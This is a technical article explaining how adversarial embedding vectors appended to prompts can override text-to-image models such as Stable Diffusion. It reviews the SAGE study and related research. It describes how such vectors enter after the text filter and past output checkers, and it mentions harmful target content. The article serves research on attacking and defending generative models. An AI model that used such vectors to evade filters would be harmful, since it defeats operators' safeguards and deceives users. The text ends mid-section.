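# Prompt injection by appended embeddings in text-to-image systems

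## How a text-to-image system reads a prompt

Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and FLUX make a picture from a written description, the prompt. One network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a list of vectors (rows of numbers). Another network, the generator, makes a picture to fit that list and never receives the words themselves. Prompt injection by appended embeddings adds a vector that does not come from the user's words, so that the picture follows the addition instead of the prompt. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, found that a single added vector can be enough to do this, as when a request for a cat produced a car. Whether this endangers users depends largely on where a vector can be inserted.

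Stable Diffusion 1.x, the early versions of an openly published model, makes the best example. Its parts are few and its weights are public.

### From words to token embeddings

A small program called the tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* shows that the vocabulary in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 49,408 entries. "Puppy", for instance, is number 6829.

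The cat prompt is five tokens long. The tokenizer adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token after them, making seven. The encoder always takes 77 tokens, so the tokenizer fills the other 70 positions with padding and cuts off prompts that are too long. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the padding is the end-of-text token, repeated.

The encoder then uses each token number to look up a row of 768 numbers in a large table. This row is the token embedding. The row for "cat" is the same in every sentence. To record word order, the encoder adds a second row of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's position.

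The Calvin University notebook demonstrates this. It keeps the prompt "A picture of a puppy" but replaces the row for "puppy" with the row for token 2368, and the resulting picture shows a cat. It then uses the average of the rows for "puppy" and "skunk" and gets a cross between the two animals. The encoder processes this average even though it is not in the table and corresponds to no word.

### The text encoder and CLIP similarity

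The 77 rows then pass through the encoder proper. This is a transformer, a network whose layers let each position in a list take in information from other positions. It outputs the conditioning sequence, which is again 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers in all. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the generator receives no other information about the prompt.

In this encoder, each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it, so the output vector for "photo" is the same whether "cat" or "canoe" follows. In the notebook's puppy experiment, overwriting a word changed the vectors from that word onwards but not the earlier ones. The end-of-text token comes after all the words, and *ReFACT* (2023), a study of how to edit the facts stored in text encoders, notes that only this token can gather information from every other token.

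Its training gives it a special role as well. The encoder is one half of CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that learned from 400 million captioned pictures. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook account, describes the procedure. For a batch of N pictures and their N captions, the training program computes an N × N table of similarities. Each row then works as a multiple-choice question (which caption belongs to this picture?) and each column as the reverse question, and training raises the similarity of true pairs while lowering the rest. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

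CLIP similarity = (e_v · e_t) / (‖e_v‖ ‖e_t‖)

Here e_v is the image vector and e_t is the text vector. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The text encoder outputs 77 vectors, but e_t is computed from only one, the end-of-text vector, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix (*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, 2024).

Researchers use CLIP similarity to measure how close two inputs are in meaning. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), classifies a picture by finding the class name with the highest cosine similarity to it. Other researchers compare two pictures or two texts. Scores from these different uses are not comparable, so a score of 0.5 means little unless the reader knows what was compared. A picture that fits its prompt well typically scores only about 0.33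 against it, whereas Liu and colleagues report values such as 0.546 and 0.742 between two text inputs.

The end-of-text vector evidently carries most of a prompt's gist by itself. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, switched off the word vectors in Stable Diffusion, kept the start and end tokens, and saw no loss of image quality, which they show with sample pictures. *Padding Tone* (2025), a study of padding in six text-to-image models, replaced every vector except the end-of-text one with vectors from a blank prompt and measured how well the pictures still matched the original text. CLIP similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL. These scores slightly understate the loss, because CLIP similarity itself represents the text only by an end-of-text vector,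 so details that only the word vectors carry could disappear without lowering it much.

### The generator and cross-attention

Stable Diffusion's generator is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. It starts with a block of random numbers that represents a picture in compressed form. At each of about 30 to 50 steps, a network estimates the noise in the block, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. A decoder then expands the block into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.

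The prompt takes effect through cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built into the noise-removing network:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, the queries, has one row for each patch of the image being generated. K and V, the keys and values, have one row for each vector of the conditioning sequence, which the network computes by multiplying that vector by two learned matrices, one for keys and one for values. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pairing of a patch with a text vector. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns each patch's 77 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With just three scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, the weights would be about 0.79 for the first and just over 0.10 for each of the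 others. Multiplying by V gives each patch a weighted average of the value rows, so a patch with a high weight on "cat" gets mostly the value row for "cat".

This formula does not depend on where a row came from. Any vector of 768 numbers yields a key and a value, and the arithmetic works with 78 rows as well as with 77. Because the weights always add to 1, a row that gets more weight leaves less for the others.

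One more device strengthens the prompt's hold. Left to itself, as the notebook puts it, "the model doesn't often do what we ask". So at each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt's conditioning sequence and one with that of an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

estimate = empty + 7.5 × (prompt − empty)

The factor is commonly set to 7.5, though users can change it. At that setting, every step amplifies the effect of any difference between the conditioning sequence and an empty one severalfold.

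### How newer generators differ

In cross-attention, the image draws on the text vectors, which stay fixed after encoding. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, which puts text vectors and image patches into a single list and computes queries, keys and values for all of them, so the text vectors also change as the image forms. This can allow even padding to influence the image. According to *Padding Tone*, padding has almost no effect in Stable Diffusion XL. FLUX pads prompts to 512 positions, and the padding vectors contain almost no information after encoding but pick up visual information during generation. Images that FLUX generated from the padding positions alone had a CLIP similarity of 0.22 to the prompt, compared with 0.10 for a blank prompt and 0.33 for the full one.

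Newer systems also tend to use more text encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, two each in Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. The newer encoders include the language models T5 and Llama, which were trained on text alone and have no image encoder. Vector lengths also vary, from 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.x to 1,024 in version 2 and 2,048 in XL, so a vector made for one of these models does not fit the others.

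Autoregressive image models, such as the first DALL-E, represent a picture as a sequence of image tokens. They generate these tokens one at a time as a continuation of the text tokens, without using diffusion. They use the embeddings of this one long sequence and have no separate encoder output.

### Before the encoder or after it

A foreign vector can enter a system like Stable Diffusion either among the token embeddings, before the text encoder, or in the conditioning sequence, after it. The entry point considerably affects what the vector does and who could notice it.

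A vector added before the encoder takes up one of the 77 positions and goes through the transformer with the words. It changes the output at its own position and at every later one, including the end-of-text vector, which holds most of the prompt's overall meaning. It does not change the vectors for the words before it.

The vectors do not mix in this way after the encoder. If someone appends a vector to the finished conditioning sequence, the vectors from the user's prompt keep their exact values, and the added vector has an effect only through attention inside the generator. The end-of-text vector does not change, so a CLIP similarity calculated from it stays the same. The published wording can be misleading here, because Liu and colleagues, for example, use "token embedding" for the encoder's output.

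Legitimate tools use both places. Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023), in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, adjust the conditioning sequence directly so that users can make a picture sharper or more pleasing without rewriting the prompt. They found that small changes to the vectors produce small changes in the picture, but that 768-number vectors whose geometric length falls outside a certain range give corrupted images. Ding and colleagues compute a vector from a reference photograph and put copies of it in all 76 positions after the start token, which produces variations on the photograph without any words.

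### Textual inversion and white-box access

By far the most familiar tool of this kind works before the encoder. Suppose a user wants pictures of one particular cat. No word in the vocabulary means that cat, but a suitable token embedding might. Textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced, finds one from three to five photographs. The user chooses a placeholder word, and the program gives it a provisional embedding, usually that of a rough description such as "cat". It then adds noise to the photographs, has the generator estimate the noise under prompts like "A photo of" followed by the placeholder, and adjusts the embedding to shrink the error:

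v* = arg min over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_θ(y))‖²

In this expression, ε is the noise added, z_t is the noisy picture at step t, and ε_θ is the generator's estimate of that noise given the encoded prompt c_θ(y), which contains v. The 5,000 rounds of adjustment change only the 768 or so numbers in v, while the encoder and generator stay frozen.

The product is a small file, about three kilobytes for Stable Diffusion 1.x, and people share such files. The Calvin University notebook downloads one for a style of painting from a community library and inserts it into a prompt with a few lines of code. Using these files is the ordinary reason image software accepts vectors that no tokenizer produced. It is hard to tell by inspection what images such a file will produce, because the learned vectors typically lie far from those of real words, as Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023)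 point out in *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*.

Textual inversion adjusts the vector using gradients, which give, for each number in the vector, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. Computing them requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and gradients as well as its outputs. Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion has this access, but a customer of a closed service can only submit prompts and look at pictures. Chen and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which an attacker has a system's text encoders but none of its other parts.

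### The stages of a deployed service

A public service surrounds the encoder and generator with further stages. Details vary from one operator (the company or person that runs the service) to another, and some services leave out a stage, but a full chain looks like this:

| Stage | Works on | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting: a language model expands or tidies the user's text | words | words |
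| Text filter: a check for forbidden requests | words | words, or a refusal |
| Text encoder | words, as tokens | vectors |
| Generator | vectors | pixels |
| Output checker: a classifier that inspects the finished image | pixels | the image, or a refusal |

Both points of entry come after the text filter. One is inside the encoder stage, between the token embedding table and the transformer, and the other is between the encoder and the generator. In either case, a filter that examines only the written prompt would receive "a photo of a cat". The output checker receives the altered picture, but it is designed to catch forbidden content, so it would pass a harmless picture of a car even if the user had asked for a cat.

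## The experiment in which one added vector replaced the prompt

Liu and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University, two German research institutions and ByteDance, wanted to find the mistakes of text-to-image models automatically, not to hijack prompts. Earlier researchers had mostly thought up difficult prompts by hand. The team released a first version in 2023 as *Intriguing Properties of Text-guided Diffusion Models* and presented the final paper in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

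Their program, SAGE, takes a simple request such as "a photo of a cat" and searches for changes to the input that remove the cat from the picture. It can change the written prompt, the random noise the picture starts from, or a vector added to the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually handled "a photo of a cat and fish" well, but 97% of its pictures for "a photo of a cat fighting fish" had no cat, because the model treated "cat fighting fish" as a type of fish. Adding a vector was much more effective than changing the words, and it overrode the prompt.

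### How the search finds a vector

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a cat" and the aim is to get a car instead. SAGE adds one vector, written [x], after the prompt. It has the same length as a single token's vector, and all its numbers start at zero. The generator makes a picture from the prompt and [x] together. Image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture, then estimate how likely the picture is to show a cat and how likely it is to show a car. At first, they find a cat.

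The program then uses gradients to calculate, for each number in [x], whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the cat less likely and the car more likely. It shifts the numbers accordingly, has the generator make another picture, and repeats. The user's words, the text encoder and the generator stay the same throughout. After enough rounds, the classifiers detect a car instead of a cat.

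Unlike textual inversion, SAGE needs no photographs, because the classifiers' estimates show whether the vector is improving. The vectors it finds usually lie far from those of real words, so nobody could produce them by typing.

The basic search is only for a way to remove the cat from the picture, and anything can appear in its place. To get a particular object, such as a car, Liu and colleagues also reward pictures that the classifiers label as a car and that have a high CLIP similarity to the text "a photo of a car".

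The starting noise stays fixed during a search, so the resulting vector could in principle work for only one picture. Liu and colleagues therefore tested each finished vector on 100 pictures made from fresh random noise.

### Why one classifier was not enough

A search like this can appear to succeed when it has failed. Researchers have long known that tiny, well-chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier miss an obvious object. Because SAGE rewards any picture in which the classifier finds no cat, it might find a vector that yields a perfectly good cat which the classifier misses. That would be a fault in the classifier and would give no information about the generator.

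Liu and colleagues responded by adding up the estimates of several networks, since a picture is less likely to fool all of them at once. They began with a standard classifier, an object detector and a classifier designed for degraded images. The group still made mistakes when a picture's style changed drastically, and it remained sensitive to specially crafted noise. They therefore trained another classifier on edge maps, which are line drawings without colour or texture, so that it had to recognise objects by their shape.

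They then compared the two versions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, running each 40 times. Human raters confirmed the reported failure as real in 13 runs (32.5%) without the outline classifier and in 31 runs (77.5%) with it. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Without the outline classifier, about two-thirds of the failures attributed to the generator were the classifiers' own errors. Studies of this kind that rely on one classifier and no human check may overcount failures in the same way.

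### The main results

The main experiment covered 20 everyday objects, including cats, dogs, cars, laptops, chairs and butterflies. Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment 512 times. They counted a search for a vector as successful only if more than 80% of the 100 test pictures lacked the requested object.

For the human check, three raters chosen at random from seven graduate students scored each picture from 1 (nothing to do with the prompt) to 5 (a precise match). A picture counted as correct if its average score was 3 or more. The scores were fairly consistent. For about three-quarters of the pictures, all three raters gave the same score or one differed by a single point.

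The results for added vectors were as follows:

| Model | Searches that succeeded, according to human raters | Pictures that failed, after successful searches | Average CLIP similarity to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 0.698 |
| DeepFloyd | 84.2% | 82.5% | 0.610 |
| GLIDE | 88.0% | 94.7% | 0.677 |

The classifiers labeled every search on all three models a success. The human raters rejected about one in eight to one in six of these successes, so the improved classifiers still overcounted successes somewhat.

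When Liu and colleagues drew vectors at random for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, none met the standard for success. An arbitrary foreign vector is therefore not enough to override a prompt, and someone has to search for one that works.

Written prompts also did worse than vectors. Human raters confirmed success in 59.8% of the searches for a written prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.1, even though a prompt counted as a success if as few as 10% of its pictures failed. A search for words has to produce readable text, whereas a search for a vector can use any numbers within a set range.

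DeepFloyd, which encodes text with a large version of T5 instead of CLIP, avoided many of the mistakes that Stable Diffusion made with written prompts. For requests that depend on how a noun and a verb fit together, such as "a cat drawing a flower", Stable Diffusion failed 90.4% of the time and DeepFloyd 26.5%. Yet an added vector worked almost as often on DeepFloyd as on the other two models. Better language processing evidently gave little protection, and the weakness is not limited to models that encode prompts with CLIP.

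Liu and colleagues say that human annotators verified all the failures, but the paper gives no total for the scores collected. With 100 pictures for each of 512 vectors and three scores per picture, a single model would need more than 150,000 scores. The seven annotators may well have scored only a sample.

### What the failure rates count

The 86.7% for Stable Diffusion is an average over only the successful searches, so it is not the chance that an added vector defeats a prompt. A search counted as successful only if it spoiled more than 80% of its pictures, which means the average had to be above 80%. DeepFloyd's 82.5% is barely above that minimum.

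A fairer figure includes unsuccessful searches. On Stable Diffusion, 87.5% of searches succeeded, and 86.7% of the pictures made after a successful search failed. Multiplying the two gives about a 76% chance that someone who runs one search and makes one picture gets both a confirmed success and a failed picture. The same calculation gives about 69% for DeepFloyd and 83% for GLIDE. These rates are still high, and they slightly understate the effect because an unsuccessful search can also make some pictures fail.

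All the percentages in the table also measure only how often the picture failed to show what the user asked for, not how often it showed a chosen target. If the prompt asks for a cat, a picture of a car, an empty room or a shapeless blur counts as a failure.

### The similarity scores for the cat and the car

Liu and colleagues describe the cat-to-car vector in more detail than their other examples. In their CLIP similarity comparison, the altered input, "A photo of a cat [x]", scored 0.742 against "A photo of a cat" and 0.546 against "A photo of a car". The input was still closer to the cat prompt by this measure, yet they write that it "will always generate a car".

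"Always" is probably a little strong. In the paper's opening example, which also adds one vector to a request for a cat, the failure rate is 92%. That may be a different vector, but it suggests that a few images can still show a cat.

By contrast, typing the word "car" after the prompt is likely to produce a picture with both a cat and a car, according to Liu and colleagues. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* that adding the target's name to a prompt does not replace the original object. So the vector [x] cannot simply be a stand-in for the word "car", because it also removes the cat, which the word does not reliably do.

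Liu and colleagues say that the added vector has little effect on CLIP similarity, and they conclude that it acts on the image-making process and leaves the model's interpretation of the prompt largely intact. The two scores support this only weakly. A cosine of 0.742 means that the two vectors are about 42 degrees apart, and 0.546 means about 57 degrees, while an unchanged prompt would be at zero. Forty-two degrees does not look like a slight change, but to judge it we would need to know how far a harmless addition, such as "outdoors", moves the same prompt, and Liu and colleagues do not give that figure. The example is also somewhat favourable to their point, because the average for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was lower, at 0.698.

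Similarity between two texts is also an imperfect measure of shared meaning. Yang and colleagues filled each of 100 sentence templates with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person", then mapped the resulting CLIP text vectors. The vectors for the four subjects were mixed together. Prompts built on the same template could lie close together even when one was about a cat and the other about a bird. A high score may therefore reflect shared wording more than a shared subject. The comparison between 0.742 and 0.546 is more reliable than either number alone, because both reference prompts begin with "a photo of a".

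It is also unclear exactly what Liu and colleagues compared. Their formulas attach [x] to the output of the text encoder, where it cannot change the end-of-text vector, so the usual CLIP similarity to the original prompt should have been exactly 1. The score was 0.742, so either [x] passed through the encoder for the comparison, or the comparison used more than the end-of-text vector. Their definition, the similarity between the embedding with the added token and the one without it, fits both possibilities. Anyone building an embedding monitor on this score would first need to know which one the paper used.

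### Universal embeddings and chosen targets

Liu and colleagues claim that some added vectors work on many prompts. A vector that worked on only one would be of limited use, because each new prompt would require a new search. In their examples, the same vector overrides requests for different objects and requests with different sentence patterns, so that the pictures contain only the target.

The only evidence that these embeddings are universal is a set of examples. Liu and colleagues don't report how many prompts they tried or how often a vector carried over from one prompt to another. In the abstract they describe adding a vector to "any input prompts", but elsewhere on their project page they call the vectors universal in the sense that they "cause failures across a variety of input prompts". The examples support the second claim, which is considerably weaker.

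Liu and colleagues say that a single vector can also produce "a variety of specified target objects", and that longer additions, such as three vectors, can easily produce any object class. This implies that one vector is not always enough, but they report no success rate for either length. Some of the targets they demonstrated were harmful content.

Yang and colleagues measured both properties, though for written words instead of vectors. They searched for four ordinary English words that, when added to the end of a prompt, would replace one object with another. They made 100 pictures for each of the 20 possible swaps among cars, dogs, people, birds and knives. They excluded the target's 20 closest synonyms from the search. One resulting prompt, "a photo of bird fiercely buick solved belonged", produced cars.

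Their standard of success was stricter than SAGE's, because an object detector had to find the target and fail to find the original object. This happened in 81.8% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 86.4% from version 2.1. With four random words, it happened in less than 1%. In one case, the four words together turned a car into a bird although each word alone left the car in place, so the effect does not always come from one suggestive word.

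Yang and colleagues then tried additions found for one object on three others. An addition that turned dogs into people also worked in 99% of pictures when the prompt named a different object, while one that turned knives into cars worked in only 34%. In this experiment, how well an addition worked on other prompts depended heavily on the objects involved. The search had looked for words that worked on one prompt at a time, so their wider effect was a by-product. The vectors that SAGE finds may well behave similarly, because Liu and colleagues also search one prompt at a time.

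Each word becomes a vector when it enters the encoder, so a search that can set four vectors freely at that point could do at least as well as the best four words. That does not mean one vector would be enough. A single added word can have some effect. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) includes examples such as adding "pepperoni" to steer a prompt towards pizza and "pelican" to steer one towards a toucan. These are again selected examples, so they do not show how often this works.

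### The access that the search requires

SAGE needs white-box access because the program must trace the classifiers' estimates back through the picture and the generator to the added vector. Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd and GLIDE allow this because their weights are public. Liu and colleagues ran the vector searches on a single V100, a graphics card that was already several years old.

Using the finished vector requires no further gradients, but it requires a system that accepts vectors. Added text transfers more easily between systems. When Yang and colleagues typed words found with Stable Diffusion 1.4 into version 2.1, the words replaced the object in 50.4% of pictures. Words found with version 2.1 replaced it in 66.8% of pictures made with version 1.4. No comparable figure exists for vectors, which cannot be transferred between these versions because each version uses vectors of a different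 length.

### Tests on newer models

All the models in the SAGE experiment date from 2023 or earlier. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the universal embeddings or a test of them on a model released in 2025 or 2026. This gap is serious because today's image generators differ from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in their text encoders, their size and the way they combine text with the image.

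Researchers have continued to look for failures in these systems, but mostly with written prompts and older models. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) searches for written prompts, rather than added vectors, that mislead Stable Diffusion, and traces the problem to the fragility of the CLIP text encoder. *FailureAtlas*, a later and much larger search that also covers Stable Diffusion models, looks for the smallest concepts that make a picture go wrong, and it doesn't test added vectors either.

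The closest evidence from a newer model comes from an unrelated field, image restoration. *Your Pre-trained Diffusion Model Secretly Knows Restoration* (2026) used gradients to learn vectors that make FLUX.1 Dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, remove haze, rain, snow or blur from a picture. Learned vectors can therefore steer a large modern generator. However, the method used 512 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, about 1.6 million numbers in all, whereas a single added vector in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 1,024. The vectors also did not have to override a user's prompt.

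FLUX.2's prompt template is another reason to doubt that the 2023 result carries over unchanged. FLUX.2 places the user's prompt inside this template, a fixed instruction that the user never sees, and a language model encodes the whole text. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured where the generator's attention goes across 553 test prompts. The template has 33 tokens, and the prompts averaged about eight. The template received 92% of the attention from the image to the text, and about 3.3 times as much per token as the prompt.

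An added vector in FLUX.2 would therefore compete mostly with the template and much less with the user's words. That might make an override harder, because the template already receives most of the attention, or easier, if an added vector could draw attention as strongly as a template token does. The attention figures do not show which is right, and finding out would require running a search like SAGE on FLUX.2.

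## Why one vector can outweigh a whole prompt

Liu and colleagues showed that an added vector can override a prompt, but they did not trace what the vector does inside the generator. They think the override happens because CLIP gives too much weight to nouns and to the last word of its input. At least two other explanations are possible. One is that attention divides a fixed total weight among all the text vectors, so more for one leaves less for the others. Another is that a search that can choose any numbers may find vectors that no word produces. Other experiments, mostly on ordinary prompts, allow a partial test of each explanation.

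### Attention weights are shares of a fixed total

In cross-attention, the weights that an image patch gives to the text vectors add up to 1, and they grow exponentially with the scores. Suppose an added vector scores 5 for some patch and ten other vectors score 1 each. The added vector contributes e⁵, or about 148, and the other ten together contribute 10 × e, or about 27, so the added vector gets 148 / (148 + 27), or about 85%, of the weight. Against 76 vectors that score 1, it would still get about 42%. These scores are invented, but a vector that scores four points higher than the others always gets as much weight as about 55 of them combined.

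Leads of this size can occur in an unmodified model. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, averaged the attention weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 over 2,600 prompts and found that the start token always had more than 90% of the weight. If the other 76 vectors shared the rest equally, the start token's score would be about 6.5 points above theirs.

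But weight alone does not determine what the picture shows. CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, so the start vector contains no information about the words that follow it. When Yi and colleagues filled all 77 positions with the start vector, the pictures had no connection to the prompt.

A patch receives each value row multiplied by its weight, so the length and direction of the value row matter too. A vector with 10% of the weight contributes as much as one with 50% if its value row is five times as long. The start token leaves only about 10% of the weight for the rest of the prompt, so an added vector would need only about 9% of the new total to match all the words and end-of-text vectors together. Liu and colleagues report no attention weights for their vectors, so it is not known whether the vectors reach this level.

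### Swapping and blanking parts of the prompt

Yi and colleagues also tested which text vectors control the picture. They took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and exchanged the end-of-text vectors within each pair after encoding. One hybrid therefore had the words of the bird prompt and the end-of-text vectors of the chair prompt. In further runs they made the exchange only for the keys, which set the attention weights, or only for the values, which carry the content. They then measured how well the pictures matched each prompt:

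| What they swapped | CLIP similarity to the prompt that supplied the words | CLIP similarity to the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| Values only | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| Keys and values | 0.236 | 0.276 |

After a full swap, the pictures matched the end-of-text vectors better than the words. Scores from a model that answers questions about pictures support this, averaging 0.44 for the match to the end-of-text prompt and 0.33 for the match to the words. The words still had some influence, though. The key-only swap hardly changed the picture, so its two scores give rough reference values for a match and a mismatch. On that scale, the fully swapped pictures were about 70% of the way to matching the end-of-text prompt and about 40% of the way to matching the words.

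Swapping the values had far more effect than swapping the keys. Yi and colleagues think this is because the start token dominates the attention weights, whatever the other keys are. The result counts against an explanation based on attention weights alone, but it comes from the end-of-text vectors of ordinary prompts, whose keys may all be fairly similar. A vector found by search can have a very unusual key. Repeating the key and value swaps on one of the SAGE vectors would help settle the question.

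The swap also replaced many end-of-text vectors at once, and their number accounts for part of their effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "a blue bird" takes up three positions after the start token, and copies of the end-of-text token fill the remaining 73. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words to leave room for fewer copies, the pictures moved back towards the prompt that supplied the words.

Replacing vectors with zeros gave a similar result. When Yi and colleagues zeroed the word vectors, the CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell only from 0.311 to 0.300. Zeroing the end-of-text vectors instead lowered it to 0.241.

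However, dozens or hundreds of vectors can evidently have almost no effect if they contain nothing the generator can use. *Padding Tone* compared 5,000 pictures per setting, from 500 prompts with ten random starts each. It used KID, a measure that is close to zero when two sets of pictures look alike. Replacing the padding with vectors from a blank prompt barely changed the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, with KID scores of 0.01 to 0.02. Keeping the padding and replacing the words gave scores between 14.5 and 31.

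A single vector can be enough to specify a picture when nothing contradicts it. In *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) encoded "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat" for Stable Diffusion XL, then gave the generator only the vector for "dog". It drew a dog, often with sunglasses. The encoder had processed "sunglasses" before "dog", so the vector for "dog" contained some of the earlier phrase. *Padding Tone* likewise reports that the end-of-text vector alone preserved most of a prompt's content. Both experiments removed the competing words, whereas an added vector has to work while the user's words are still there.

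### The first steps settle the object

An added vector may only need to outweigh the prompt early in generation. Yi and colleagues found that the generator fixes the overall shape of a picture early and fills in details such as texture later. When they removed the text after the first 20 of 50 steps, pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average CLIP similarity of 0.971 to the normal versions. The similarity was 0.838 when they removed the text after ten steps, and 0.539 when they used no text at all.

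Liu and colleagues noticed a similar division when they searched over starting noise. Gradients from the last few steps tended to change a picture's style but keep the object's outline.

If an added vector turns the emerging shape into a car during the first ten or twenty steps, the word "cat" is unlikely to change it back. Adding the vector during those steps only would test this. The timing varies between models. In PixArt-Alpha, a newer type of generator, removing the text after 20 of 50 steps lowered the similarity to 0.744, so an added vector would probably have to be applied for longer there.

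### Vectors that no word produces

A search can try vectors that match no word, but a vector doesn't gain influence just by being unlike a word. Random vectors never met the SAGE standard for success. Yi and colleagues replaced every word vector in their prompts with random noise and left the end-of-text vectors in place. The pictures still had a CLIP similarity of 0.301 to the prompt, almost the same as when zeros replaced the word vectors, so the generator largely ignored the noise.

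The SAGE vectors may not be especially long either. According to the published settings, each search ran for at most 250 rounds and changed each number by at most 0.001 per round. A number that started at zero could therefore move at most 0.25 away from it, although the stated limit was 2.5. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, this caps the length at 8, compared with 80 under the stated limit. CLIP's token embeddings are much shorter than its output vectors, so a length of 8 could be large for a vector added before the encoder but modest for one added after it.

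If the settings are right and the vectors entered after the encoder, as the formulas indicate, direction probably matters more than length. The matrices that compute keys and values stretch some directions more than others, so a fairly short vector can get a high attention score and a long value row if it points the right way. Gradient-based search is good at finding such directions, which random draws in a thousand dimensions almost never hit.

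### The bias towards the last word and towards nouns

Liu and colleagues write that current language representations have "a notable bias towards the final word of the input" and focus mainly on nouns. They call this the foundation of their universal embeddings. Their evidence comes from written prompts. Some failed because of one striking word, such as the name of an ethnic group in a request for a dancing cat. They say the problem is worse when that word comes last. Such prompts failed 73.3% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 38.6% in DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

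This comparison is consistent with a weakness in CLIP, but it does not isolate the effect of word order. That would require placing the same word at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise similar prompts, and the paper reports no such test. The two models also differ in more than their encoders.

The results for added vectors fit the explanation poorly. Searches succeeded almost as often on DeepFloyd as on Stable Diffusion 2.1, though DeepFloyd should have been much harder to override if a bias specific to CLIP were the main cause. Adding the plain word "car" also puts a noun last, but the usual result is a picture of both a cat and a car.

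A last-word bias could matter only if the vector passed through the encoder. If the vector is added after the encoder, its position has no effect, because cross-attention in Stable Diffusion doesn't depend on the order of the text vectors. Shuffling the rows of K and V together doesn't change the result, since each patch still adds up the same weighted rows.

The claim about nouns has somewhat better support. When Yi and colleagues combined the words of "a brown chair" with the end-of-text vectors of "a blue bird", they got a bird that kept some brown. They argue that the end-of-text vectors had already fixed the shape as a bird, which could still take on the chair's colour but not its form. If the same is true of added vectors, one that turns a cat into a car might turn "a red cat" into a red car. Liu and colleagues do not report whether colours survived.

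### Adding and subtracting meanings

An added vector might also work by cancelling the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested adding and subtracting the encoder's output vectors. They encoded "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a hat", then added the second prompt's vectors to the first's, position by position, from the noun onwards. Stable Diffusion XL then generated a dog with a hat. Subtracting vectors in the same way removed objects. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between "woman" and "man", with a cosine of 0.998.

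The evidence is mostly sample pictures, so it is unclear how often the method fails. The cosine accompanies a plot that compresses the vectors to a few dimensions. If Hu and colleagues calculated the cosine from the compressed vectors, a value near 1 would be less impressive.

Still, additivity offers a reason why a learned vector can remove a cat when the word "car" cannot. Value rows come from multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix, so the value row of a difference is the difference of the value rows. Suppose the added vector is "car minus cat". A patch then receives

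w₁ · V(cat) + w₂ · (V(car) − V(cat))

where w₁ is the weight on the user's word and w₂ is the weight on the added vector. If the weights are equal, the cat terms cancel and only V(car) remains. The added vector has removed the cat without having more weight than the word. A real prompt is harder to cancel, because the end-of-text vectors also contain the cat, but a search could compensate with a larger value row.

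Cancellation would work for only one object at a time. Subtracting a cat from a request for a dog leaves the dog, so cancellation cannot explain the examples in which one vector overrides requests for several different objects. Those vectors presumably take a large share of the attention or have a very strong value row. Both kinds of vector may exist. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with added words, one addition worked on almost any object and another mostly failed outside its original prompt, as you would expect if both mechanisms occur. Testing each SAGE vector on prompts for many other objects would help distinguish them.

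### Before and after the encoder

Where a vector is added determines how many vectors it can change. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a vector added before the encoder, directly after "a photo of a cat", changes the encoder's output at its own position and at the 70 positions after it.

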